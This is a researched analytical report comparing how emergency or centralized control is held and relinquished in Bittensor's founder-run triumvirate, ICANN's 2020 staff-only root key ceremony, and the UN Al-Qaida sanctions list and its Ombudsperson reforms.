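CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that 160.6 million votes supported the release by 2 December, enough to meet the quorum. Under the current rule, the quorum is half of all delegated tokens, with a minimum of 150 million and a maximum of 450 million. The same number of votes would have missed the 175.9 million quorum for the 2024 vote on the council's threshold. Voting was due to close on 4 December, and a successful vote is followed by a waiting period of at least 18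 days, so Binance could not receive the money before 22 December. Binance's own proposal also provides for a pause if a court forbids the transfer.

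## Bittensor: founder control in a network built to distribute AI

Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people to run and train AI models, has no elected council like Arbitrum's. Two of three developers chosen by the founders' organization can change its rules without a vote. The founders have promised since at least 2023 to give up this control.

### How Bittensor pays for AI work

Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer, founded Bittensor in 2019. Fortune (2025) describes it as a decentralized alternative to Big Tech. It pays people in its own currency, TAO, for work in subnets, which are small markets for one task each, such as generating text or predicting how proteins fold. According to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026), Bittensor had 128 active subnets in March 2026, each with up to 256 participants. Miners do the AI work and validators score it. The network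 regularly creates new TAO, called emissions. Until October 2026, when subnet owners gained some choice over the split, 41 percent of each subnet's emissions went to miners, 41 percent to validators and 18 percent to the owner.

Validators' scores count in proportion to their stake, the tokens that they and their supporters have locked up. For each miner, the network finds the stake-weighted median score, reduces scores far from it, and pays less to validators who stray from the consensus. This makes it hard for a minority to inflate a favored miner's pay. But a validator with 60 percent of a subnet's stake sets the median regardless of the others' scores.

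### The triumvirate and the senate

Originally, one secret key called sudo controlled every administrative change. Bittensor's *Governance* (2024) describes a two-part replacement. Only a "triumvirate" of three employees of the Opentensor Foundation, the founders' organization, could propose changes. A senate of up to twelve of the largest validators, each with more than 2 percent of all stake, had to approve a proposal by majority before a member of the triumvirate could carry it out. An attacker would therefore have needed both a member of the triumvirate and most of the senate.

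This was supposed to be a first step. The Opentensor Foundation (2023) planned to "slowly release control of the protocol" as the network matured. But according to a roadmap Bittensor published in early 2026, the foundation had kept "careful operational control" since the beginning. The triumvirate's members had held their keys since early in the network's history, and any two of them could use sudo. The foundation also controlled the computers that add new transactions to the blockchain.

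By mid-2026 the senate no longer existed. Bittensor's *Governance* (2026) states that "there is no on-chain voting today" and that developers have removed the senate's code, but gives no date for the removal. In February, Bittensor's *Senator's Guide to BTCLI* (2026) still had instructions for senators but described governance as "in a transitional state".

### The halt of July 2024

On 2 July 2024 an attacker stole about 32,000 TAO, worth $8 million, from users' wallets. Manifold's *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024) explains that the attacker had used leaked credentials in May to upload a fake version of Bittensor's official software package. When users unlocked their wallets, the fake package sent their keys to a web address resembling the foundation's.

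According to the foundation's timeline, reported in The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024), the theft began at 7:06 p.m. Universal Time. The foundation noticed unusual transfers at 7:26, and at 7:41 it stopped all transactions by putting the network's validators behind a firewall. The response took 35 minutes, close to the median for small groups of key holders in *Legitimate Overrides*. The foundation could act this fast because it controlled the machines, and the fifteen minutes between detection and shutdown left little time to consult the senate.

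Others acted even faster. Manifold, a company that builds on Bittensor, helped close a bridge to Ethereum at 7:31, after the attacker had moved 3,000 TAO across it. The attacker didn't realize the bridge was closed and sent another 10,000 TAO, nearly a third of the stolen money, into it.

The foundation also decided when to reopen the network. On 4 July it promised to restore transactions gradually after reviewing its code. A day later it was still working on a way to protect wallets at risk, according to ChainCatcher's *OpenTensor Foundation* (2024). By 12 July it was releasing ordinary upgrades again, so the network had probably reopened by then.

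The 12 July upgrade also built a "safe mode" into the blockchain. Bittensor's *Chain Release Notes* (2024) explains that a highly privileged user can block most transactions for a set period and then extend it. This made an improvised power permanent and let whoever had used it decide whether to prolong the block. But the feature had already appeared in an undated test release, so the developers may have planned it before the theft.

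The halt was temporary and seems proportionate to the danger. It showed how much power the foundation already had but did not shift more power to it. Central control had also contributed to the danger, because users relied on one official package and, according to Manifold, the foundation had no automated checks before a release.

### Why Covenant AI left

Covenant AI ran three subnets and had produced the network's best-known achievement, a language model with 72 billion parameters called Covenant-72B. It finished training the model on 10 March 2026, using more than 70 independent computers around the world. Yellow's *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit* (2026) reports that anyone with good enough hardware could take part and that Covenant published the weights for others to use. The model beat Meta's LLaMA-2-70B on a common test of general knowledge. That was a modest standard by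 2026, since Meta had released its model in 2023, but the price of TAO rose by about 90 percent that March.

On 9 April Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) quotes Dare's accusation that Steeves "maintains effective control over the triumvirate" and makes changes whenever he likes. Dare also made four specific charges, which Steeves answered the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

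| Dare's charge | Steeves's answer |
|---|---|
| Steeves suspended emissions to Covenant's subnets | He had no ability to do so. He sold some of his tokens in the subnets because they were not running |
| He took away the team's power to moderate its own channels | He briefly stopped Dare from deleting honest criticism, then restored the power |
| He deprecated the subnets' infrastructure on his own | He was not sure what this meant |
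| He timed large, visible token sales to put pressure on Covenant | The sales were less than 1 percent of what he had invested in Dare's teams |

The dispute over emissions may be partly about wording. Under rules introduced in December 2025, a subnet's emissions depended on how much TAO flowed into and out of it, so a large holder could reduce a team's income just by selling. Steeves said his sales had affected emissions in the same way as anyone else's. If so, he needed no special privilege to hurt Covenant, though the sales alone don't show whether he meant to.

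His statement that he could not suspend emissions may also be true only in the sense that he could not do it alone, since using sudo takes two signatures. Two months later, on 22 June, the foundation stopped emissions to 57 subnets that had no working code or paid no miners, as listed in *A Lot Has Been Happening in Bittensor Lately, Let’s Unpack Them* on TAO Daily, a Bittensor news site. The article called this routine maintenance and said the foundation would consider reinstating subnets case by case. This shows that the foundation could suspend emissions in June, but not that anyone used that power against Covenant in April.

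Steeves did not respond to the broader charge that he controlled the triumvirate. On the day of Dare's announcement, a new website called Tao Papers published material that it attributed to several whistleblowers. Unchained reported the site's claim that 38 of 41 network upgrades between 2023 and 2026 were proposed, first signed and deployed from infrastructure that Steeves controlled. The site also claimed that the other two members of the triumvirate added their signatures within minutes, without public discussion.

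Anyone can check the order and timing of signatures on a public blockchain. It is harder to verify who controlled the infrastructure, and this part of the claim rests on the site's own evidence. Quick signatures are also ambiguous, because the other two may have reviewed the code in private beforehand. Even if the figures are right and one person ran nearly all the upgrades, the others may still have been able to refuse.

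The best evidence for Dare's broader charge came from Steeves. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Roadmap to a 1,000-Year Intelligence Federation* summarizes an essay he published in June under his online name, Const. In the essay, he acknowledged that Bittensor was not decentralized in the way Bitcoin is, and that he decided its core direction with a small group of trusted engineers. He largely conceded who was in charge, but did not concede that he had punished Covenant.

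Some users also criticized Covenant for leaving without warning its community. Covenant, which had accused Steeves of using token sales as a weapon, then sold about 37,000 TAO for roughly $10.2 million, according to Yellow. TAO had fallen from $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement. Covenant's sale averaged about $276 per token, so it probably sold mostly after the fall and did not profit from it, though the sale may have pushed the price down further. Unlike the community that left Steem for Hive, Covenant did not copy the network, but it could continue its work elsewhere.

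### What changed between April and December

Steeves first responded by proposing a rule to make subnet owners easier to replace. On the evening of the announcement, he wrote that Bittensor would "invent lock-based subnet ownership", and he presented a full proposal about a week later. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* reports that the proposal first targeted the three subnets Covenant had left. According to macrozack's *From crisis to conviction*, Steeves also relaunched one of them himself.

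The rule took effect in July. *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026) explains that people who lock up a subnet's tokens gradually build up a score called conviction. With a permanent lock of L tokens, the score after t days is about L × (1 − e^(−t/43)), so it reaches 63 percent of L after 43 days. Once a subnet was a year old and its total conviction exceeded 10 percent of its tokens, ownership went to whoever had the most conviction. In August the developers raised the threshold to 18 percent and required a single account to reach it. At the July rate, a challenger who locks 25 percent of the eligible tokens would need about 55 days to reach 18 percent. The challenger would also need more conviction than the current owner, whose locks count in full immediately.

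This gives token holders some power over the people who run subnets, but none over the triumvirate. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* noted in May that takeovers would not be possible until someone used sudo to enable them.

On 2 April, a week before Covenant left, the foundation moved core development to a new organization, Latent 11, handing it nine code repositories that included the main tools for using the network. BlockEden.xyz, a company that sells blockchain infrastructure, argued that this concentrated maintenance of the tools in one organization but separated control of the code from control of voting rights. By July core development had moved again, and the tools, the blockchain software and the documentation were all in one repository under the name RaoFoundation.

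Outsiders did gain a better way to check upgrades. Rao Foundation's *Runtime 452 (proposed)*, from August, explains how to rebuild the new software and compare it byte for byte with the version awaiting approval. The triumvirate still had to sign before the upgrade could run. Public verification makes it harder to hide code in an upgrade, but it doesn't give anyone else a vote on whether to adopt it.

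Root Reborn, a plan to let the largest validators reinvest their supporters' earnings in subnets of their choice, showed the limits of public criticism. In June Yuma, one of the network's top validators, warned that validators could steer money to subnets in which they had a stake. It asked for more testing and a formal risk analysis before any launch. Bittensor's *Releases* (2026) shows that Root Reborn went live in July. The developers later limited how much a validator could put into any one subnet, which may have answered part of the criticism, but Yuma had no vote on whether to delay the launch.

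In May Steeves had also promised a new voting system for that summer and said the foundation would dissolve itself. By 11 June the system's code was neither finished nor running on a development network, according to Taostats' *Governance* (2026). Bittensor's list of releases includes upgrades from July to October and several still to come, but not the voting system. The founders and low participation have both slowed progress. TAO Daily's *Church of Rao Calls for Broader Community Input* reported in February that few people had joined the discussion about the redesign.

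The written plan also became weaker. Both the early roadmap and Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), updated in August, would let two members of the triumvirate approve a proposal. Validators and subnet owners, with sixteen seats for each group, would then have a chance to stop it.

| | Early 2026 roadmap | August 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed to cancel a proposal | 9 of 16 in either group | 17 of up to 32 in both groups combined |
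| Longest delay that objectors can cause | Doubles with each "no" vote, from a base of one hour | Two days |
| Replacing the triumvirate | Each group can replace one member every six months | Only through a proposal that the triumvirate itself must first approve |

Under the roadmap, eight objectors in one group could have delayed a proposal by 256 hours, or almost eleven days. The old senate had to approve proposals, but in both versions a proposal takes effect unless enough people object, so low turnout would favour the triumvirate. The August plan would put no check on the triumvirate until all the seats are filled.

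### Who holds the stake

The main academic measurement of Bittensor concerns stake rather than the sudo keys. In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) analysed all 64 subnets that existed between March 2023 and February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1 percent of wallets held 90 percent of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, less than 1 percent of wallets could form a majority. Both work at FLock.io, which also develops decentralized AI and so has some interest in the comparison.

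These figures overstate the concentration because they count the many miners with hardly any stake as holders. The median HHI was 0.089, about what it would be if eleven people held equal shares. A typical subnet therefore had a small group of large holders but no majority holder. Some subnets were far more concentrated, including one with an HHI of almost 1. Larger and older subnets tended to be less concentrated.

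Lui and Sun also found that validators' rewards correlated with their stake at roughly 0.80 to 0.95. Miners' rewards correlated with the scores for their work at only 0.10 to 0.30, a serious weakness in a market that is supposed to pay for good AI. The data end just before an upgrade that changed how subnets compete for emissions, so they don't cover the network as it was when Covenant left.

More importantly, stake does not determine who holds the triumvirate's keys. Two people could change the software even if, as Steeves argues, ownership of TAO is more evenly spread than token ownership on most large blockchains. The triumvirate's Nakamoto coefficient is therefore 2 regardless of how tokens are distributed, or 1 if Dare is right that Steeves controls the group.

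### Was control ever shared?

Control could have drifted back to Bittensor's founders only if it had first left them, and the senate was the only body that might have held it. If senators ever refused an upgrade and the triumvirate accepted the refusal, control was shared for a time, and removing the senate returned it to the founders. But the foundation's own description of its unbroken operational control suggests that the senate was never much of a restraint, so it is more likely that the founders never handed control over.

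Security pressure probably did not create the concentration of control, since the foundation had its powers before the 2024 theft and Covenant complained about powers that Steeves had failed to give up. The timing does not suggest oligarchic drift either, because the same people had held the keys from early on.

Security pressure may still have helped delay the handover. The foundation says it kept control "to protect the project". In June Steeves argued that AI moves too fast for democratic decision-making, and that some critics were bad actors who used decentralization as a shield. The foundation's quick action to stop the theft gives the argument about speed some support. But while an emergency halt takes minutes, Root Reborn was a change to how investors earn money, and a few weeks of voting on it would have done little harm.

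Steeves compares Bittensor to Bitcoin, whose creator kept control for about two and a half years. He expects to give up the keys by about the end of 2027, when Bittensor will have been running for more than six years. At ENS, voters lent power to a security council, and an expiry date limits that power. Bittensor's token holders never lent the triumvirate its keys, and Steeves's date is only an estimate that depends on when he judges the network to be ready.

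## The internet's root key: shared control through the 2020 emergency

In April 2020, the staff of a single organization temporarily took charge of the credentials that unlock the internet's root key. Volunteers from several countries normally hold these credentials, and by 2022 they were attending in person again. Public records cover this arrangement before, during and after the emergency, whereas Bittensor's founders may never have shared control.

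### What the root key protects

The domain name system translates names like example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. To look up a name, a program called a resolver starts from a list called the root zone, which shows where to find the servers for .org, .uk and every other ending. The original system had no strong way to check that an answer was genuine, so a set of security extensions called DNSSEC adds digital signatures. Signatures at each level of the system confirm the keys of the level below, and the root key is at the top. Resolvers store the public half of this key in advance and use it to check everything below it.

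Anyone who could secretly use the private half of the key could forge a chain of valid signatures for any protected name. They would still have to get the false answers to users, for instance by intercepting traffic. Davies (2020) explains in *Root KSK Management in 2020* that the system is designed mainly to prevent undetected access, because its operators can replace a key they know has been misused. AI companies have no such remedy for stolen model weights, since nobody can recall the copies.

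Two organizations divide the signing work. PTI keeps the root key and performs a set of technical tasks known as IANA. PTI is an affiliate of ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names. Verisign, a US company, keeps the working keys that sign the root zone itself. The root key is routinely used only to sign Verisign's keys. PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) bars anyone who helps control access to the root key from doing the same for Verisign's keys.

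### How a key ceremony works

PTI keeps the root key at two secure sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. About four times a year, participants meet at one of them for a key ceremony:

1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends IANA a file with the keys it wants signed for the next quarter, as described in CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023).
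2. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness together open the safe room.
3. Two safe controllers give access to the signing devices and to a set of safe deposit boxes.
4. At least three of the site's seven volunteers open their boxes with physical keys. They take out the cards that activate a signing device, which is built to resist tampering.
5. Participants compare a short fingerprint of the file with the original, the device signs the keys, and IANA sends the signatures to Verisign.

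This takes at least seven people in four roles, and nobody may hold more than one. PTI estimates that if 5 percent of its trusted people are dishonest, the chance of finding enough dishonest people to fill all the roles is less than one in a million. The calculation assumes that whether one person is dishonest is independent of whether the others are, and that assumption matters as much here as it does for Arbitrum's council.

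Recovering the root key requires more people than routine signing. If every signing device failed, PTI could restore the key from an encrypted backup, but only with five of seven other volunteers, who each hold a share of the key to that backup. The higher number makes sense because recovery creates a new copy of the root key. However, three absences are enough to prevent recovery, while routine signing can go ahead with four people absent.

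IANA follows a detailed script, streams the ceremony and publishes the recordings, logs and software. The volunteers also act as witnesses. According to *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, they give feedback during the ceremony and report back to the wider internet community.

However, the volunteers' keys do not give them an absolute veto, because staff can drill the boxes open, as they had already done after two volunteers resigned. The volunteers mainly make it hard to use the root key without anyone noticing.

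Physical security can also keep out authorized people. On 11 February 2020 the lock on a safe failed, and staff had to have the safe drilled open. The drilling took about 20 hours over two days, and staff worried that volunteers would have to fly home before it was finished. The ceremony took place four days late.

### The staff-only ceremony of April 2020

In *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, Davies (2020) reported on 31 March that some participants had withdrawn and others could not get flights, so he was not confident of a normal quorum on 23 April. A short delay could not solve this problem. The existing signatures lasted only until the end of June, and without new ones, resolvers that check signatures would have started rejecting genuine answers in July.

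ICANN's *Minutes* (2020) record that the board approved four options, from most to least desirable.

| Option | Who would take part in person | When to move to the next option | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Normal ceremony in Culpeper | At least three volunteers from any country | ICANN is not confident of holding it on 23 April | Vice president for IANA |
| B. Ceremony on another date | Three volunteers who live in the US | ICANN cannot confidently commit to it or hold it by 8 May | President of ICANN |
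| C. Ceremony in El Segundo | Staff from the Los Angeles area | ICANN cannot hold it by 19 June | Board of ICANN |
| D. Stop signing the root zone | Nobody | None: this is the last resort | None |

Each step further from normal practice needed approval from someone more senior. Only part of the plan existed before the pandemic. ICANN had designed the sites so that staff could hold a ceremony alone after a disaster, but Davies acknowledged that the conditions for doing so "had not been well defined".

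On 6 April an internal committee changed the rules to allow the new options, so the organization about to gain temporary control wrote the terms itself. It had no duty to ask for public comment, but it consulted the volunteers, the auditor, Verisign and several technical mailing lists.

Staff also began preparing for option C before the board approved it. On 14 April, two days before the board met, Davies wrote that his team was already working with four volunteers to send their credentials to stand-ins near Los Angeles, in a message that Sarras (2020) forwarded in *Update on KSK Ceremony 41*.

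The El Segundo volunteers lived as far apart as Mauritius, Spain, Russia, Tanzania and Uruguay (Murphy, 2020, *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says*). Four of the seven wrapped their keys in opaque material, sealed them in tamper-evident bags and posted them to four different staff members. In March, Myasoedov (2020) had warned on a mailing list that using the credentials without the volunteers present would "shatter confidence" in the whole model.

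Seven people held the ceremony on 23 April, according to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*. Seven is the normal minimum, but all of them worked for ICANN or PTI. The one-in-a-million estimate is hard to apply to colleagues whose employer could give them all the same instruction.

The volunteers still watched on a private video call and could interrupt, and the auditor and Verisign also followed remotely. IANA published footage from three cameras, an annotated script and the signing logs on its page *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020). These checks made misuse likely to be noticed, but they were weaker than the normal ones. A volunteer at an ordinary ceremony can refuse to open a box, whereas one who objected in April 2020 would have had to rely on the staff to stop.

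The staff signed enough keys for nine months instead of the usual three. ICANN had first planned for six, and chose nine after hearing from the volunteers. It stored the extra signatures and released them to Verisign a quarter at a time. Pavez (2020) reported sending the last batch on 16 November.

Davies noted that signing so far ahead had risks of its own. But it reduced how often staff had to use the root key without the volunteers in the room. The April ceremony and a second nine-month signing in February 2021 together covered six quarters, which would normally have taken six ceremonies.

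### How the volunteers came back

In December 2020, ICANN's board extended the arrangement to cover 2021, "beyond the period originally envisaged", because travel restrictions were still in force (*Approved Board Resolutions*, 2020).

Normal procedures returned in stages. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, a list of every ceremony, shows that staff went back to signing one quarter at a time on 14 October 2021. Face-to-face ceremonies resumed in 2022, according to a timeline from NOG.FI, a Finnish group of network operators. The practice statement of April 2025 again requires three of the seven volunteers to be present for routine signing.

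The pandemic also interrupted the turnover of volunteers. ICANN had planned to replace two of them in April 2020 but dropped this from the agenda, and IANA's list shows no replacements until May 2022. The list shows fourteen replacements from then until November 2025, across the 21 positions at both sites and in the recovery group. If oligarchic drift had set in among the volunteers, one would expect few replacements.

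ICANN's written procedures still give it emergency authority. PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) lets staff receive the volunteers' keys by courier or drill open their boxes if too few volunteers can attend before signatures expire. Once enough can attend in person, staff have to schedule a new ceremony and hand out new keys to the boxes. The procedure defines when the exception begins and how it ends, but executives can approve a plan to sign for several quarters at once without going to ICANN's board.

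### Why ICANN gave control back

The most convincing explanation is that ICANN had little to gain by keeping the credentials. They gave staff no income and no say over which names exist. ICANN could have used them to forge signatures, but only in secret, and discovery would have destroyed confidence in its own system. Davies makes a similar point, that DNSSEC provides security only if people believe nobody has compromised the key. ICANN also needed outsiders to vouch for its conduct, so it had reason to want the volunteers back. Bittensor's founders would lose much more by giving up their keys, because the keys let them change the rules of a market they also invest in.

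The narrow task also made the staff easier to supervise. Observers knew in advance which keys Verisign wanted signed and could check the log afterwards. An emergency council that decides whether an AI model is too dangerous to release would be much harder to supervise, because observers could watch every step and still disagree about the decision.

The end date probably mattered less than it seems. ICANN had to hold another ceremony because its signatures were expiring, but it did not have to invite the volunteers. Its board also renewed the emergency arrangement, as Compound's voters did with their guardian. One difference is that everyone could see when international travel became possible again, whereas the risk of an attack on Compound never clearly passed. An expiry date may work best when people can tell that the danger has ended.

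The written plan limited what staff could do and let the volunteers know what to expect. Public discussion of the plan may also have made it harder for ICANN to let the exception continue quietly. Because all these conditions were present together, this one case cannot show which of them was necessary. It is clearer that the travel restrictions caused the temporary concentration, since control moved within weeks of them, after ten years of ordinary ceremonies, and moved back after they eased.

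### Who holds the larger powers

A sceptic could argue that this success is weak evidence about shared governance, because the ceremony protects a technical act while others make the important decisions. PTI checks and accepts requests to change the root zone, including the records of national domains. Verisign then makes the changes, signs the new version and distributes it to the twelve organizations that run the root servers. The volunteers don't approve any of these steps, so someone who wanted to disable a country's domain would have more success pressuring PTI or Verisign than recruiting three volunteers.

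The US government used to oversee these tasks through a contract with ICANN. The contract expired on 1 October 2016, after a judge in Texas rejected a last-minute challenge by four state attorneys general, according to Managing IP's *Domain name system transitions to private sector*. Internet users, businesses, domain registries and governments now share oversight of ICANN. But both key sites are in the United States, as are PTI and Verisign, so the volunteers' many nationalities offer limited protection against an American court order.

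The volunteers do not control their own rules either. The committee that changed those rules in 2020 consists of representatives of PTI and ICANN. It alone decides whether an amendment is important enough to require public notice, and it can make urgent security amendments that take effect as soon as it publishes them.

This objection seems largely right. The ceremony usefully makes it hard for PTI's staff to misuse the root key in secret, but we can't infer from the events of 2020 whether ICANN would hand back a more valuable power.

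In the recent replacement of the root key, ICANN again set the timetable and the volunteers again helped unlock the equipment. Preparations began in 2020 for a change in 2021, but the volunteers could not travel. IANA generated a new key in 2023 but abandoned it because the signing devices were nearing the end of their life. It generated another in April 2024 and published it in January 2025. By July 2026, ICANN reported that more than 95 percent of the resolvers sending it data had accepted the new key.

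The root zone switched to the new key on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relayed ICANN's announcement that the change had gone as planned, though some systems had reported problems. ICANN intends to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. IANA plans to delete it in April 2027 and generate the next key a day later.

ICANN has also proposed changing the key's algorithm from RSA to the newer ECDSA. This time it asked for public comments, and ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) records its responses to the concerns people raised.

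## The UN terrorism sanctions list and the return of emergency powers

The UN Security Council can require every country to freeze a person's money by adding that person's name to a list. This power is worth far more to its holder than the credentials ICANN's staff held in 2020. The fifteen-member Council expanded the power quickly after the attacks of September 2001. Over the next ten years, courts and other governments pushed the Council into accepting limits.

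### How the list grew

The list started as a measure against one regime, the Taliban. In October 1999 the Council adopted resolution 1267, which froze the Taliban's funds because they were sheltering Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan. In December 2000 the Council extended the freeze to bin Laden and his associates for twelve months. A committee of all fifteen Council members keeps the list.

After September 2001 the committee added names much faster. It listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, that October. In January 2002 the Council dropped both the requirement of a link to Afghanistan and the sanctions' end date. The new resolution provided for a review after a year, but the only outcomes it mentioned were that the Council would continue the sanctions or "improve" them. By mid-2008 the list had 488 names.

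When a government proposed a name, the committee added it without a hearing unless a member objected. Removing a name also took the agreement of all fifteen members, so any one of them could keep somebody on the list indefinitely. The members formally shared this power equally, but ten of them leave the Council after two years, while the five permanent members always have a seat on the committee.

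The threat explains part of this design. Someone who hears about a freeze in advance can move the money, so there is good reason to keep it secret until it takes effect. That reason mostly disappears afterwards, yet people stayed on the list for years without seeing the evidence against them.

### The Kadi judgments

The Security Council relies on governments to freeze accounts. The European Union did this for all its member states through a regulation, which EU courts can strike down. Kadi asked them to, but a lower court refused in 2005 because it thought it could check the Security Council's decisions only against a few fundamental rules of international law.

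In September 2008 the European Court of Justice overturned that ruling. It held that the regulation violated Kadi's rights to be heard and to effective review by a court, and unjustifiably restricted his property rights. The court accepted that the authorities did not have to warn him before the freeze, but said they should have told him the reasons afterwards.

Kadi's money stayed frozen after he won, because the court left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure. The EU sent him a summary of its reasons for listing him, considered his reply and listed him again. He sued again and won in 2010, and the EU institutions appealed. The Court of Justice rejected the appeal in July 2013, nine months after the UN had taken him off its own list.

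The 2013 judgment went further than the first by requiring judges to check that at least one of the stated reasons has enough evidence behind it. In Kadi's case, the authorities had produced none. Where a government says its evidence is secret, the judges can examine it themselves and decide how much the person needs to know. The court also found that the UN's own procedure still did not provide effective judicial protection, even though the Council had improved it by then.

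EU judges had no authority over the Security Council, but they had leverage because the Council needed EU states to carry out its decisions. If one large region stops enforcing a freeze, suspects have somewhere to keep their money. Even the governments that most strongly supported the list therefore had a reason to improve its procedure. Courts have less leverage over a body that can carry out its own decisions, as Arbitrum's council did when it froze stolen money.

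Relying on outside courts also has drawbacks. Governments may share less intelligence if foreign judges can ask to see it, and when many courts can review a list, the most lenient court determines how strong it is. The protection was also slow, since Kadi spent eleven years on the UN list.

### How a name comes off the list

The Council reformed its procedure in stages. In December 2006 it created a focal point, an office in the UN Secretariat that receives requests for removal from the list (Biersteker and van den Herik, 2026, *Enhancing the legitimacy of UN Security Council sanctions*). The office passed requests on to governments but could not make recommendations. In December 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson to examine requests independently, and in June 2011 it gave the Ombudsperson's recommendations real force.

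The Council created the focal point almost two years before its first defeat in court, so the judgments cannot be the only cause of the reforms. A group of governments was also calling for fairer procedures. Biersteker and van den Herik list thirteen current members, including Germany and Switzerland. The timing of the later reforms fits the court cases better. The Council created the Ombudsperson fifteen months after the 2008 judgment and strengthened the post less than nine months after Kadi won again in 2010.

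The most important change in 2011 was that when the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off the list after 60 days unless all fifteen committee members agree to keep it. One government can no longer block a removal by objecting in the committee, but it can ask for the case to go to the full Council, where the permanent members have a veto. The sanctions then continue until the Council decides.

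Recent cases fit this rule. The dates below come from two reports by Richard Malanjum, a Malaysian judge who was then the Ombudsperson: Malanjum (2024), *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson*, and Malanjum (2025), *Lettre datée du 28 mars 2025*.

| Case | Request sent to committee | Report presented | Committee's decision | Days from report to decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
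| 106 | 26 May 2023 | 5 July 2024 | 5 July 2024 | 0 | Refused |
| 107 | 23 June 2023 | 21 June 2024 | 23 August 2024 | 63 | Removed |
| 108 | 21 September 2023 | 7 October 2024 | 7 October 2024 | 0 | Refused |
| 109 | 28 December 2023 | 23 December 2024 | 21 February 2025 | 60 | Removed |
| 111 | 12 February 2024 | 7 March 2025 | 7 March 2025 | 0 | Refused |

The committee refused requests on the day it heard the report. Both removals came about 60 days later, which would fit the members letting the deadline pass. Each case took twelve to fourteen months in total.

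By March 2025 the committee had decided 105 cases that went through the whole process, granting 72 requests (69 percent) and refusing 33, according to Malanjum. Those decisions removed 67 people and 28 organizations from the list. Bahamas Customs' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* reproduces the UN's notice of another removal through the Ombudsperson in June 2025.

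People with weak cases may not apply, so this success rate does not mean that most of the list was wrong. The Ombudsperson considers only whether there is enough reason to keep someone on the list now, and makes no finding on whether the committee listed them by mistake. A person who had supported Al-Qaida can therefore come off the list after cutting ties with it.

Few people apply. The office had accepted 112 requests by March 2025, an average of between seven and eight a year. Malanjum suspected that many people on the list did not know they could apply.

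Those who do apply depend on governments to share what they know. The office has 22 standing agreements or arrangements for access to classified information, but in the two cases that ended between April and September 2024, seven states did not reply to it. A lack of replies can help the petitioner, since Malanjum expected governments to defend a listing with more than the published summary, but it can also leave Malanjum to judge a security risk on little evidence.

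### What lies outside the Ombudsperson's reach

The Ombudsperson can review only the list for Al-Qaida and Islamic State, not the separate list to which the Council moved the Taliban in June 2011. Biersteker and van den Herik point out that most of the people and organizations under UN sanctions are on lists unrelated to terrorism. In 2024 the Council decided to create a stronger focal point for those people and organizations, and asked the Secretary-General to fill the post within three months. Several countries complained in a joint statement published by the Swiss government (2025) that the post was still vacant more than sixteen months later.

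The Ombudsperson's office is also less independent than its title suggests. Malanjum worked on a consultant's contract, which became less secure as the UN ran short of cash. The shortage delayed translations, and he once had to cancel an interview with a petitioner because there was no money for the trip. The interview took place after the committee granted two extra months. In March 2025 he resigned, effective that October, more than sixteen months before the end of the term set out in the United Nations' *Letter dated 21 June 2024 from the Secretary-General* (2024).

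Permanent members have a further advantage when somebody applies a second time to be removed from the list, because they can consult the Ombudsperson's earlier reports on that person and other committee members may not have them. Malanjum asked the committee to let him share those reports with the other states involved.

The Council's members could not agree who should chair the Iran sanctions committee, and the dispute then disrupted all the sanctions committees. By August 2026, the deadlock over committee chairs had lasted eight months. The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026) reports that the Council's president, a post that rotates monthly, stood in to keep urgent work going.

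None of this repealed the safeguards, but while the Ombudsperson's post is empty, nobody can make the recommendation that starts the 60-day clock, and the names stay on the list. The sanctions have no end date, but the Ombudsperson's mandate ends on 17 June 2027 unless the Council renews it. Inaction therefore favours the sanctions, whereas at Compound and ENS the emergency power lapses if voters do nothing.

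Governments have a much faster route. In November 2025 the Council itself removed Syria's new president and his interior minister in resolution 2799, according to the Maltese Sanctions Monitoring Board's *ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Regime*. On 24 October 2026 the committee removed three men linked to the Al-Nusrah Front, a Syrian armed group that is no longer on the list. Mr. Sanctions' *October 26, 2026* (2026) reprints the UN's announcement that the state that had proposed listing them asked for their removal. These decisions may have been sensible, but they depended on a government wanting the person off the list, so the Ombudsperson matters most to people whom no government wants to help.

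### When emergency powers become permanent

The political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen compared the sanctions list with other crises in his book *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019). In an article from the same year, *International authority and the emergency problematique*, he describes how the Security Council, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the European Union each stretched the limits of their authority in a large crisis and infringed on the rights of those who had to obey.

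The book examines six cases to explain why some of these powers become permanent while others shrink again. Kreuder-Sonnen summarizes his answer, which he calls a proportionality theory, in *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, published by E-International Relations. After the emergency, supporters want to make the new powers normal and opponents want to contain them. The side that argues more convincingly about whether the powers are proportionate to the danger tends to win. He tested this theory against two other explanations, an organization's design and the balance of power among its member states, and concluded that his own did better.

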